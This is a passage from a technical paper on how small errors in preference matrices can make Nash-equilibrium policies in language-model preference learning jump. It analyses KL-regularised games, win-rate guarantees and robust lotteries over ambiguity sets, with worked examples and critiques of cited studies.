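The best support for this view comes from comparing x̂ with x. The floor applies to every opponent, so x̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against x. Because x is an equilibrium, nothing beats it more than half the time. The true population therefore prefers x̂ to x between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 of the time, even if the two have no options in common. In the example with d, a survey would need about 1.5 million comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer a to b, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

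Liu and colleagues call the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games interchangeable, since each guarantees that no opponent can exploit it. Bhatia and colleagues note that the payoff stays close to its original value even when the equilibrium changes substantially. Both statements are correct, but they concern only payoffs, and neither rules out other effects of changing the policy.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is "the only evaluation that can matter based on preference data alone". They derive this from two conditions on a policy's score. When there is only one prompt, one answer and one rival answer, the score must increase with the probability that people prefer the answer to its rival. When there are several of each, the score must be an average that weights prompts, answers and rival answers by how often they occur. Only win rates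 against a chosen rival, or averages of some increasing function of the preference probabilities, meet both conditions.

The experiments also suggest that errors in the preference model may not be the main problem in practice. They used either a learned preference model or the "oracle" model that had produced the preference labels to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Using the oracle did not reliably lead to higher win rates. How well training had minimised its loss predicted win rates better than the choice of preference model did. But the experiments measured only average win rates against the starting model, so they don't show whether errors changed the trained model's answers.

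### Where the argument fails

The theorem that supports the first premise counts against the second. Zhang and Ranganath prove their result for a rival that the user chooses, whereas the worst-case win rate uses whichever rival gives the policy its lowest win rate. The worst-case win rate also fails their averaging condition. In the cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, always picking a, b or c gives worst-case win rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Weighted by the equilibrium probabilities, these average 0.317, but the equilibrium mixture has a worst-case win rate of 0.5. If the chosen rival is d, their measure is 0.90 for a and 0.51 for b. Preference data alone can therefore distinguish policies with almost equal worst-case win rates. The conflict disappears under the Bradley–Terry model, because one policy maximises the win rate against every rival.

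A sensible opponent who wants to win would not pick d. But people usually compare a chatbot with an earlier version or a competing product, and nobody designs these to minimize its win rate. The Borda rule instead scores each option by its average win rate against all the others, but Bhatia and colleagues point out that the winner can change when someone adds copies of an existing option. Protecting win rates against weak opponents requires deciding how much each of them should count.

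A near-tie in the whole population also doesn't mean that individuals are indifferent. In the example, everyone strictly prefers one of a and b to the other. This is clearer when users can ask for another answer. Pásztor and colleagues calculate that if a policy picks evenly among three answers, a user has a 56% chance of seeing her favourite within two draws and 70% within three. In the earlier cycle with leads of 0.02, a small error replaced the even mixture with "always a" and lowered the worst-case win rate only to 0.48. But if each answer is the favourite of a third of users, "always a" means that two thirds of users never see their favourite, however often they ask.

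Another weakness of the premise that only preference matters is that raters may miss something important. For example, two pieces of code may look equally good to them although one has a security flaw. If their votes split almost evenly, a tiny error in the preference matrix can switch the policy from the safe code to the flawed code, and no win rate from the same raters will show the problem. This is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's claim, which covers only what preference data can show.

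A policy's win rate can rise while another measure of quality falls, as happened with the policies trained by Pásztor and colleagues. Their system writes a first answer and then revises it. Revision raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.0% to 44.6%, but lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, from 71.7% to 61.9%. Training was probably not the main cause of the drop, since the original model's accuracy also fell, from 67.5% to 59.9%, when it was asked to revise.

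An overall vote can hide even visible differences between policies. Bhatia and colleagues describe two self-driving policies, one designed for comfort and the other for speed, and in their example 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. If the vote were close to 50%, a small error could switch the choice from the comfortable policy to the fast one, and only their separate matrices for each criterion would show what had changed.

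### Auditing and reproducing a policy

If an auditor tests a model for harmful answers and the developer later retrains it on slightly different preference data, the audit results may no longer apply. Total variation distance is the largest difference in how often two policies produce any given kind of answer. At a distance of 0.05, a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the audited policy's output can make up at most 6% of the new policy's. At a distance of 1, the maximum, some kind of answer can go from never occurring to always occurring. The win-rate guarantee gives no upper bound below 1 on this distance.

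Balcan and Braverman similarly argue that using an equilibrium to predict behaviour "will be meaningless" if a small error in the payoffs moves it far from every true equilibrium. They are writing about real players, such as companies competing in a market. Nobody actually plays the preference game, but the objection also applies to a researcher who wants to predict what a language model will write after retraining. A developer can avoid the problem for an existing model by saving its weights, but anyone who tries to reproduce the policy from newly collected comparisons still faces it.

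Another objection to mixed equilibria, from Pásztor and colleagues, is that randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. They are concerned with variation between answers from one policy, which a jump can increase or decrease. A jump from an even mixture to "always a" makes each answer more predictable but the policy as a whole harder to reproduce.

Nash averaging scores each system by its win rate against the equilibrium, so the scores jump when the equilibrium does. In the example, d's score rises from 10% to 49% when the equilibrium switches from a to b. Lanctot and colleagues also criticise Nash averaging as potentially very sensitive to which systems take part. Their own method ranks systems instead. It places the systems in the equilibrium first, removes them, and solves the remaining game. This ranking changes from a-b-d to b-a-d, which is a much smaller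 disruption.

### One table for each prompt

Each prompt a language model answers has its own preference matrix. If the uniform error differs between prompts, the model's average win rate is at least 1/2 minus the average error, even against a rival that always gives the answer most likely to beat the model's. The average win rate can stay the same even when a large share of the model's answers change.

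Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with three possible answers whose win rates are as in the example with d. On half the prompts a beats b 50.1% of the time, and on the other half b beats a by the same amount. The true equilibrium policy answers a on 500 prompts and b on 500, and wins 70.5% of the time on average against a baseline that always answers d. The following table shows what happens if small errors reverse the contest between a and b on 500 prompts:

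| Policy | Prompts with a changed answer | Average win rate against d | Average win rate against the true equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True equilibrium** | 0 | 0.705 | 0.5000 |
| **Errors favour a and b equally often** | 500 | 0.705 | 0.4995 |
| **All the errors favour b** | 500 | 0.510 | 0.4995 |

When the errors are balanced, the win rate against d falls from 90% to 51% on 250 prompts and rises from 51% to 90% on another 250, so the average stays the same. When the errors all favour b, perhaps because b is longer and the preference model favours length, the average against d falls sharply. The win rate against the true policy is the same in both cases. A steady average against a baseline is therefore some evidence that the errors don't all go in the same direction, but it isn't evidence that the answers are stable.

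AI judges are also less consistent on single prompts than on averages. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found that preferences among three models fit no ranking on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on the models. The rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. After averaging over prompts, there were no cycles among the 20 models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared AI judges with teachers who had chosen which of two texts was easier for students to understand, and found that the judges were often indecisive about close pairs. One judge, Gemma-3-4B, was inconsistent far more often than GPT-5.4-nano, but its overall ranking of the texts did not agree significantly less with the teachers'. Neither study trained a policy on the verdicts, but a small error on a close pair can also change the equilibrium.

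Average performance can rise even as performance becomes less even across prompts. Liu and colleagues simulated a series of models, each of which had to have the highest Elo rating when it was added. Because Elo rewards average performance, the models improved mainly in the skills that the prompts tested most often, and their abilities became less evenly spread. A developer can check for this by comparing the old and new policies' answers and win rates on each kind of prompt.

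## Stabilising the policy with a penalty, and what it costs

In Nash learning from human feedback, each player is usually penalised for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. This penalty ensures that a small error in the preference matrix moves the equilibrium only slightly. It also weakens the win-rate guarantee, which disappears against answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

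### The regularised game

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a strategy x and a reference policy r it is

KL(x‖r) = Σ_i x_i log(x_i / r_i),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when x equals r. For the strategy "always j" it is log(1/r_j), which grows as r picks j less often. A player who uses x against y receives

xᵀPy − τ KL(x‖r) + τ KL(y‖r).

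The temperature τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowers each player's payoff for their own departure from r and raises it for the other player's, so the two payoffs still add up to 1. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a preference model is likely to be more accurate on answers like those the reference policy writes, and a developer may want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

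At an equilibrium x, moving a little weight from one option to another cannot help, so (Px)_i − τ log(x_i/r_i) must be the same for every option i. Rearranging gives

x_i ∝ r_i exp((Px)_i / τ).

Each option starts from its reference probability and gains weight according to its win rate against x itself. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept it traces to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). In such an equilibrium, players choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones.

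Training on a single reward leads to a similar formula. Zeng and colleagues explain that multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling gives the best policy under a penalty of weight β. Those rewards are fixed in advance, but win rates in the game depend on the policy, so x appears on both sides of the game's equation.

When τ is very large, x is close to r. As τ approaches zero, x approaches whichever equilibrium of the original game has the smallest divergence from r. If r is uniform, this is the highest-entropy equilibrium, which Nash averaging also selects.

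### A limit on how far the policy can move

Let x be the regularised equilibrium for P and x̂ the one for P̂, both with the same r and τ. The proof that they are close takes four steps.

1. Taking logarithms of the two equilibrium conditions and subtracting removes r. For some constant c, τ(log x_i − log x̂_i) = (Px − P̂x̂)_i + c for every i.
2. Multiply by x_i − x̂_i and add over all options. The constant drops out because both strategies sum to 1, and the left side becomes τ[KL(x‖x̂) + KL(x̂‖x)].
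3. Write Px − P̂x̂ as P(x − x̂) + (P − P̂)x̂. By the constant-sum condition, (x − x̂)ᵀP(x − x̂) is half the square of the sum of the entries of x − x̂, which is zero.
4. What remains is

τ[KL(x‖x̂) + KL(x̂‖x)] = (x − x̂)ᵀ(P − P̂)x̂.

Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between x and x̂. The right side is at most εD. Pinsker's inequality makes each divergence at least D²/2, so the left side is at least τD². Therefore

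D ≤ ε/τ,

and the total variation distance, which is half of D, is at most ε/(2τ). If P̂ = P, the right side is zero and the two strategies must be equal, which proves that the equilibrium is unique.

Pinsker's inequality is loose when the strategies are far apart. Replacing it with the smallest possible sum of the two divergences at a given distance tightens the bound to tanh(ε/(2τ)). The two bounds are almost the same for small errors, but the new one is always below 1.

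With two options and a uniform reference policy, the weight on a is the logistic function of its lead divided by τ:

x_a = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead/τ)).

At τ = 0.01, changing the lead from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the weight on a from 0.27 to 0.73, a distance of 0.46. Without the penalty, the weight would go from 0 to 1. For this error of 0.02, the simple limit is 1 and the improved limit is 0.76, so both are larger than the actual distance.

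The penalty also reduces the jump in the computed strategy in the cycle where all three true leads are 0.02 and the learned table wrongly has a beating c by 0.001. Without the penalty, the computed strategy was "always a", at a distance of 0.67 from the true equilibrium. With τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, the computed weights on a, b and c are about 0.57, 0.19 and 0.24. The distance falls to 0.23, and the true worst-case win rate rises from 48% to 49.3%. This example is favourable to the penalty because the uniform reference policy happens to be the true equilibrium.

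The penalty also steadies win rates against a weak baseline. In the earlier example, an error of 0.002 switched the policy from a to b and lowered its win rate against the baseline d from 90% to 51%. With τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, the same error moves the weight on a from 0.525 to 0.475, and the win rate against d from 71.5% to 69.5%. The penalty prevents the drop to 51%, but it also lowers the win rate without the error from 90% to 71.5%.

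### The price in win rate

The regularised game has a value of 1/2, so x guarantees a penalised payoff of at least 1/2 against any opponent. Suppose the opponent always picks j. Then

(win rate of x against j) − τ KL(x‖r) + τ log(1/r_j) ≥ 1/2.

Because KL(x‖r) is never negative, the win rate against j is at least

1/2 − τ log(1/r_j).

The penalty can make the policy lose to an option even when the preference matrix is exact. With ten equally likely options, log(1/r_j) is 2.30, so the loss may be up to 0.115 at τ = 0.05 and 0.023 at τ = 0.01.

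The actual loss can be a sizeable fraction of this bound. Suppose one of the ten options beats each of the others by 0.105, and the others tie. At τ = 0.05, the regularised strategy picks the best option 48% of the time and loses to it by 0.055, about half the bound. Always picking the best option would lose nothing. With more options, the largest loss in this kind of table gets closer to the bound.

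An error in the matrix adds at most ε to the loss, as in the original game, but often much less. Suppose x̂ plays in the true regularised game. The opponent's best response multiplies each r_i by exp((Px̂)_i/τ), whereas x̂ multiplies it by exp((P̂x̂)_i/τ). These two policies differ only because of errors of at most ε in the win rates. The amount that x̂ can lose is exactly τ times the divergence of x̂ from the best response, and Hoeffding's lemma limits this to

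ε²/(2τ).

The loss is quadratic in ε because x̂ is already close to the best response, and small deviations near the maximum of a smooth function reduce its value only slightly. The combined guarantee against option j is therefore a win rate of at least 1/2 − τ log(1/r_j) − min(ε, ε²/(2τ)).

For ten equally likely options and ε = 0.02, the bounds are:

| τ | Largest total variation distance, ε/(2τ) | Loss from the penalty | Loss from the error | Guaranteed win rate |
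|---|---|---|---|---|
| **no penalty** | 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| **0.01** | 1 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.457 |
| **0.02** | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.444 |
| **0.05** | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.004 | 0.381 |
| **0.10** | 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.268 |

At τ = 0.01 the loss is small, but the limit on how far the policy can move is useless, and even the improved limit is 0.76. At τ = 0.05 the policy can move by at most 0.2, but its guaranteed win rate is only 38%.

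While the bound on the policy's movement is below 1, its product with the bound on the loss from the penalty is (ε/2) log(1/r_j) at every temperature τ. Raising τ therefore tightens the movement bound and loosens the loss bound by the same factor. Improving both requires a smaller error or a reference policy that gives strong options more probability.

### Answers that the reference policy rarely gives

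The bound on the loss grows with log(1/r_j), which can be very large for language models. Zeng and colleagues write the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word fragments the model produces one at a time. If an answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, log(1/r_j) is 69. At τ = 0.01 the bound then allows a loss of 0.69, but no policy can lose by more than 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee even a 40% win rate against this answer, τ would have to be at most 0.0014. With τ that small, limiting the policy's movement to 0.1 would require an error below 0.0003 in every entry of the table.

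The failure is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that people prefer this answer to every other answer 90% of the time. At τ = 0.01, its win rate raises its weight relative to the others by a factor of e⁴⁰, but the reference policy gives it a probability of only about e⁻⁶⁹. The regularised policy therefore almost never writes this answer, and people prefer what it does write to this answer only 10% of the time. Most individual long texts, including good ones, are at least this unlikely under the reference policy.

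A more useful guarantee covers kinds of answers. Suppose the reference policy gives some kind of answer with probability q, and an opponent draws only answers of that kind, in the same proportions as the reference policy. The opponent's divergence from r is then log(1/q), so x wins at least 1/2 − τ log(1/q) of the time. For a kind that makes up 1% of the reference policy's answers, x's win rate is at most 0.046 below 1/2 at τ = 0.01, and at most 0.23 below at τ = 0.05. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the answers, but it doesn't protect against an opponent who finds the best answer of that kind.

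On the exact matrix, the penalty never pushes the policy's win rate against the reference policy below 1/2. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so x beats it at least 1/2 + τ KL(x‖r) of the time. A good win rate against the starting model is therefore partly a result of the method, and is no evidence that the policy does well against answers the starting model rarely writes.

The penalty also helps with near-duplicates. If two paraphrases have win rates within η of each other against x, the ratio of their weights differs from the ratio of their reference probabilities by a factor of at most exp(η/τ). When η is small compared with τ, a tiny lead no longer gives one paraphrase all the weight. If the paraphrases have identical win rates, adding more of them doesn't change their combined weight as long as their combined reference probability stays the same. But if the reference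 policy is uniform over a list of options, each added copy raises that combined reference probability.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* meets a similar obstacle with a different approach. Its simpler method, Best-of-Nash, draws N answers from the reference policy, fills in their preference matrix with an imperfect preference model, and solves the game without a penalty. The duality gap is at most 3·C·ε, where ε here is the root-mean-square error on pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy, and C is one over the smallest probability that policy gives any answer. The guarantee also requires N to be at least 4C·log(2/ε). If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, C is a million. The paper also constructs problems in which a gap proportional to C·ε is unavoidable, so a better algorithm would not remove the difficulty in general.

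### What carries over from rewards

*The Policy Cliff* studies the same kind of instability when a language model maximises a reward instead of playing a game. Xu (2025) models text generation as a sequence of decisions, one per token, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ < 1 at each step. If each reward changes by at most ε, the value of each choice under the best policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), but the best policy itself can still change abruptly.

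To prove this, Xu takes a point in the text where several next tokens are tied for best and raises the value of one of them by a tiny amount, which makes it the only best choice. Working backwards from the new values gives a reward function that would produce them, and it is almost the same as the original. A policy that always picked another of the tied tokens must now switch completely. A policy that spread its probability evenly over m tied tokens must also jump, by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is 0.9 for ten tokens.

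Xu then adds a bonus for entropy with weight α. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from a uniform reference policy. The total variation distance between the two next-token distributions is then at most

(largest change in reward) / (2α(1 − γ)).

If only the immediate reward matters (γ = 0), the constant is 1/(2α), the same as 1/(2τ) in the preference game. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 times larger. The distances can also add up over a long text, because Xu's limit applies to each token separately. The limit for the preference game treats a whole answer as one option and has neither problem, although the loss term log(1/r_j) grows with the length of the answer. Xu notes that entropy regularisation makes outputs less decisive and can give noticeable probability to subtly flawed or fabricated content whose reward is nearly the highest.

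The experiments in *The Policy Cliff* concern its claim of fragility. Xu trained a vision-language model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each group. A second model used the same data but a slightly modified safety reward model. A third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Both changes greatly changed scores on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

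These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight without giving its size, so readers can't compare the shift in behaviour with the shift in reward. The comparison also uses only one model per condition, and Xu acknowledges that training noise commonly makes repeated runs differ. The benchmark scores show that behaviour changed, but not that the best policy jumped. All three models used the same regularisation, so the experiments don't test the proposed remedy.

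Xu also reinterprets other researchers' results, where the size of the changes to the reward is similarly uncertain. For example, Aggarwal and Welleck rewarded a model for correct answers and subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed a requested length. The model learned to control its length without becoming less accurate. Xu sees this penalty as a small tie-breaker between equally correct answers. But a correct answer earns 1, and an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, so the penalty was not necessarily small.

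In preference games, as in reward problems, the value is stable but the best policy can jump. In a reward problem, any tie for the best action lets the policy jump. In a game, the policy can jump only if the preference matrix has more than one equilibrium. A tie alone is not enough, because the options in a mixed equilibrium always tie against it.

The proof of continuity also needs an extra condition in a game. With fixed rewards, only the error changes the payoffs, but in a game the opponent's policy also changes, which alters the payoffs again and could amplify the original shift. This second effect cancels in step 3 because the true table is constant-sum. If the learned table isn't constant-sum, there may be several self-play equilibria, but each is still within the same distance of x.

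For example, suppose people are evenly split between a and b, but a preference model gives the first answer a win rate of 0.52 when the two answers are identical and 0.48 when they differ. Each player then does better by giving the same answer as the other. With τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, self-play has three equilibria, in which the weight on a is about 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98. Two training runs on the same preference model could therefore end up favouring opposite answers. Averaging the model's outputs for the two orders sets every entry to 0.5 and leaves only the equilibrium at 0.5.

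### Learning from estimated preferences

The identity behind the continuity proof also shows which errors change the policy. If both tables meet the constant-sum condition, x̂ᵀ(P − P̂)x̂ is zero, and the right side of the identity reduces to xᵀ(P − P̂)x̂. This is the average error over pairs with one answer drawn from the true equilibrium and the other from the computed one. Errors about answers that neither policy produces don't affect the distance between the two policies.

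With a strong enough penalty, a small *average* error is therefore enough for stability. If the options' win rates against x span a range of Δ, no option's weight can exceed its reference probability times exp(Δ/τ). Suppose Δ is 0.1 for both x and x̂, and τ is also 0.1. The average error over pairs of answers from the two policies is then at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the average error over pairs from the reference policy. If the reference-policy average is 0.005, the total variation distance between x and x̂ is at most 0.30, even if a few rare pairs have very large errors. At τ = 0.05 the factor is 55, and the bound on the distance exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative. This supports the first reason that Munos and colleagues give for the penalty, but only when τ is large compared with the differences in win rate.

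The penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed. When each comparison is an independent sample, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the loss bound ε²/(2τ) shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the earlier calculation for ten options, about 9,400 comparisons per pair gave an error of 0.02 with 95% confidence. At τ = 0.05, the resulting loss in the regularised game is at most 0.004. A quarter as many comparisons give an error of 0.04 and a loss of at most 0.016, which is less than the unregularised bound of 0.02 with the full sample. But these figures measure only the loss in penalised payoff, and more data does not remove the loss from the penalty itself.

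Horwitz and colleagues study a broader class of games, in which players care about how much their results vary as well as about their average win rate. For learning from a fixed dataset, they report a rate of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for the ordinary regularised game, with constants that depend on how risk-averse the players are. Their convergence guarantee depends on the penalty weight minus a term for the risk measure, so a more risk-sensitive game needs a stronger penalty to keep the same guarantee.

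The temperature also affects how long training takes to approach the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that, for their main algorithm, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T exact updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). By Pinsker's inequality, this guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.05 after about 640,000 updates at τ = 0.05 and 16 million at τ = 0.01. These are worst-case figures for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, but real training uses approximate updates to a neural network. Any remaining distance from the equilibrium adds to the shift caused by errors in the preference model.

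Only some of the settings in these algorithms change the equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* applies the same regularised game to models that generate images. In the update that Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive, the new policy is proportional to

exp(win rate/η) × (reference policy)^(τ/η) × (previous policy)^(1 − τ/η),

where η is the weight of a second penalty, for moving away from the previous policy. A higher τ/η makes each update rely more on the reference policy and less on the previous one. But once the policy stops changing, η cancels out, and the formula becomes the equilibrium condition with τ alone. A large η can make training smoother without making its destination any less sensitive to errors.

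Other published coefficients also differ from τ. Munos and colleagues got their best summarisation results with a mixing parameter between 0.125 and 0.375, but this parameter sets how much of the reference policy goes into the *opponent*. The second algorithm in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* uses a coefficient β to penalise departures from earlier steps of the solver. The algorithm's win rates hardly changed with β, which is evidence that the solver is easy to tune. The policy it returns can still jump when the preference model changes slightly, because the algorithm approximates an equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

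## Choosing a policy against a whole set of possible matrices

A penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy whether or not the preference matrix is accurate. Another remedy begins with how wrong the matrix could be. The developer describes all the matrices that the data leave possible, which form an ambiguity set, and picks the strategy that does best when both the opponent's option and the matrix are as unfavourable as the set allows:

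maximise over x the smallest value of Σ_i x_i P_ij, over all options j and all matrices P in the set.

We call this smallest value the robust score of x. If the true matrix is in the set, x's worst-case win rate under that matrix is at least its robust score. When the set contains every constant-sum matrix within ε of P̂, the ordinary equilibrium x̂ has a robust score of at least 1/2 − ε. The robust choice has the highest robust score, so its guarantee is at least as good, but it is not always less sensitive to errors.

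### Two options

Suppose the learned lead m of a over b is between −ε and ε, so the data don't settle which option people prefer. The true lead could be as low as m − ε or as high as m + ε. A strategy that picks a with probability x_a loses to b by at most x_a(ε − m), and to a by at most (1 − x_a)(ε + m). Raising x_a increases the possible loss to b and reduces the possible loss to a, so the best choice makes the two equal:

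x_a = (m + ε)/(2ε).

The weight on a rises linearly from 0 at m = −ε to 1 at m = ε, and stays at 0 or 1 beyond those points. With ε = 0.02, a learned win rate of 50.1% gives a weight of 0.525 and one of 49.9% gives 0.475, whereas the ordinary equilibrium switches from "always a" to "always b" between those two win rates.

Mixing also improves the floor. The largest possible loss is (ε² − m²)/(2ε), which is ε/2 when m = 0, whereas always picking a could then lose ε. If the strategy picks b half the time, half of its comparisons with b are between b and itself. The constant-sum condition fixes those at 1/2, so an error in the table can affect only the other half.

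If the learned lead is correct, this protection was unnecessary, and the strategy loses m(ε − m)/(2ε) to the better option. This loss is at most ε/8, but for a given lead it grows with the radius of the set. For example, if a truly leads by 0.1 and the table is right, a radius of 0.05 leaves the strategy at "always a", while a radius of 0.2 puts a quarter of the weight on b and loses 0.025.

A change of δ in the learned lead moves the robust weight by at most δ/(2ε), so the weight is steady only when δ is small compared with ε. Two estimates that are each within ε of the truth can differ by 2ε, which is enough to move the weight from 0 to 1. Near a tie, the robust weight changes with the lead at the same rate as the weight under a penalty with τ = ε/2 and a uniform reference policy, but the two differ at larger leads. At a lead of ε, the robust rule always picks a, while the penalised policy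 picks b 12% of the time.

### Three or more options

A strategy meets option j itself with probability x_j, so a uniform error can lower its win rate against j by at most ε(1 − x_j). Provided no learned entry is within ε of 0 or 1, the robust score is therefore

1/2 − ε + min over j of (average learned lead of x over j + εx_j).

Maximising this is the same as solving the learned game with a bonus of ε for the first player whenever both players pick the same option. An ordinary linear program can solve that game.

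Choosing robustly raises the guaranteed win rate by less as the number of options grows. If n options are all tied in the learned table, the robust choice is the uniform mixture, whose win rate can fall at most ε(1 − 1/n) below 50%. With ε = 0.02, the guaranteed win rate is 49% for two options and 48.2% for ten, compared with 48% for always picking the same option.

The absence of jumps doesn't carry over either. Suppose a and b tie in the learned table and c leads both by m. For m below ε/2, the robust strategy gives c a weight of

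(1 + 2m/ε)/3

and splits the rest equally between a and b. As m approaches ε/2, c's weight approaches 2/3. Just above ε/2 it is 1. At exactly ε/2, every weight on c from 2/3 to 1 has the same robust score, so the strategy jumps for the same reason as an ordinary equilibrium does at a tie. The ambiguity set has moved the point of the jump from a lead of zero to a lead of ε/2 without removing it.

With a uniform-error set, adding a copy of one option can also wrongly shift weight away from the others. If a and b tie, each gets a weight of 1/2. If the developer then adds an exact copy of b and allows the same error in its entries, all three options get 1/3. The set includes matrices in which b and its copy have different win rates, so a developer who knows they are copies should exclude those matrices.

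### Robust game theory

Optimising against a set of payoff tables predates its use on preferences. Khalaf and colleagues relate their version to the robust-optimization equilibrium that Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced in 2006. In that equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over the uncertain tables, given what the other player does. A preference game, by contrast, has only one real decision-maker. The opponent stands for whatever might beat the policy, so there is no reason to make it cautious.

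The difference matters even with two options. Let the learned lead m be smaller than ε in size, and suppose both players pick a with probability q. Each then wins exactly half the time, whatever the true matrix is. A player who changes this probability to p has a worst-case average lead of

m(p − q) − ε|p − q|,

which is negative for every p other than q. Neither player gains by changing, so every mixture of a and b is a robust equilibrium. When both players are cautious, the equilibrium condition gives no guidance in a close contest. Maximising the robust score selects one mixture.

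The risk-averse players that Horwitz and colleagues study face a single preference matrix rather than a set, so their caution protects against bad outcomes under that matrix but not directly against errors in its entries.

### Uncertainty about who votes

The set that Khalaf and colleagues study in most detail contains mixtures of known matrices. Each group of voters, such as people who write in one language, has its own preference matrix, and the overall matrix is a weighted average of these matrices, with uncertain weights. A radius of 0.1 means that up to a tenth of the total weight may move between groups. At radius 0 the robust lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at radius 1 it allows for any mix of the groups.

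Their example has three models and two groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each with 80% of the vote. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that 80% of them prefer 3 to 1. If the English share is s, the pooled lead of 3 over 1 is 0.3(1 − 2s). The other two leads in the cycle stay at 0.3. While s is below 1/2, the cycle formula gives the weights

(1, 1 − 2s, 1)/(3 − 2s).

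These weights approach (1/2, 0, 1/2) as s approaches 1/2. Once English speakers are in the majority, model 1 is a Condorcet winner and takes all the weight. Half of the total weight therefore moves from model 3 to model 1 when s passes 1/2, however small the change in s. The paper's discussion of the example stresses that the lottery moves even when every majority keeps its direction, but that movement is gradual.

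A robust lottery with a radius of 0.1 has a jump of its own. The floors below are the lowest win rates against any model when the true English share is within 0.1 of the estimate:

| Estimated English share | Maximal lottery | Its floor | Robust lottery | Its floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.480** | (0.490, 0.020, 0.490) | 0.471 | (0.446, 0.010, 0.543) | 0.471 |
| **0.495** | (0.498, 0.005, 0.498) | 0.470 | (0.905, 0.095, 0) | 0.471 |
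| **0.510** | (1, 0, 0) | 0.446 | (0.917, 0.083, 0) | 0.475 |

The robust lottery jumps by a total variation distance of 0.55 at a share of about 0.49, slightly more than the maximal lottery's jump of 0.5. This radius therefore wouldn't help a developer who wanted a policy that stays the same when the estimated share changes. The robust lottery does improve the floor, mainly where the maximal lottery relies on model 1 alone.

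With a radius of 1, the robust lottery is instead (2/3, 1/3, 0), which wins at least 40% of the time against every model in both groups, while "always 1" wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Errors in the estimated English share no longer affect the lottery, because the set now includes every possible share, but errors in the two groups' matrices still can. The drawback is that the lottery wins only 40% of the time against model 1 in every mix of the groups, even when English speakers are a clear majority and "always 1" would not lose to any model.

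Khalaf and colleagues derive the robust score from three requirements. Without uncertainty, it must equal the ordinary worst-case score. If an analyst doesn't know which of two ambiguity sets is right, a lottery's score must be the lower of its scores on the two. Each lottery's score must also change continuously with the ambiguity set. Only one score meets all three requirements. The lottery with the highest score can still change abruptly, as it does in the table, because the continuity requirement applies only to the score of a fixed lottery.

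Robust lotteries keep some useful properties of maximal lotteries. If one model at least ties with every rival under every matrix in the set, always picking it is a robust choice. Adding variants of a model that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the weights of the other models unchanged. That second property doesn't cover a variant that beats the original 50.1% of the time, the case that makes ordinary equilibria jump between near-duplicates.

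Robust lotteries can violate population-consistency. The paper constructs two ambiguity sets with the same robust lottery, an even mixture of two options. On the average of the two sets, that lottery guarantees a win rate of at most 25%, while weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the same options guarantee 33%. The worst matrix for the combined set need not be a combination of the worst matrices for the original sets.

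### How large the radius should be

When the group weights come from a sample of n votes in K groups, Khalaf and colleagues recommend a radius of

√(K/n) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n),

which covers the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that the robust lottery's expected margin under the true weights is then at least −4 times the radius against every model. Their LMArena data have 37,109 votes in four languages. With 95% confidence the radius is 0.0245, the margin is at least −0.098, and the win rate is at least 45.1%.

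The ordinary maximal lottery has a better guarantee than this. Moving a share ρ of the weight between groups changes any margin by at most 2ρ. Since the maximal lottery has a margin of at least zero under the estimated weights, its margin under the true weights is at least −2ρ, and its win rate is at least 47.6%. The robust lottery has the same guarantee, because its lowest margin over the set is at least as high as the maximal lottery's. The published proof loses a factor of two because it compares the robust lottery with the best lottery for the true weights. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust the robust lottery, but it gives no reason to prefer it to the maximal lottery. A wide radius has to be justified by expected changes in the population, which no sample-size formula measures.

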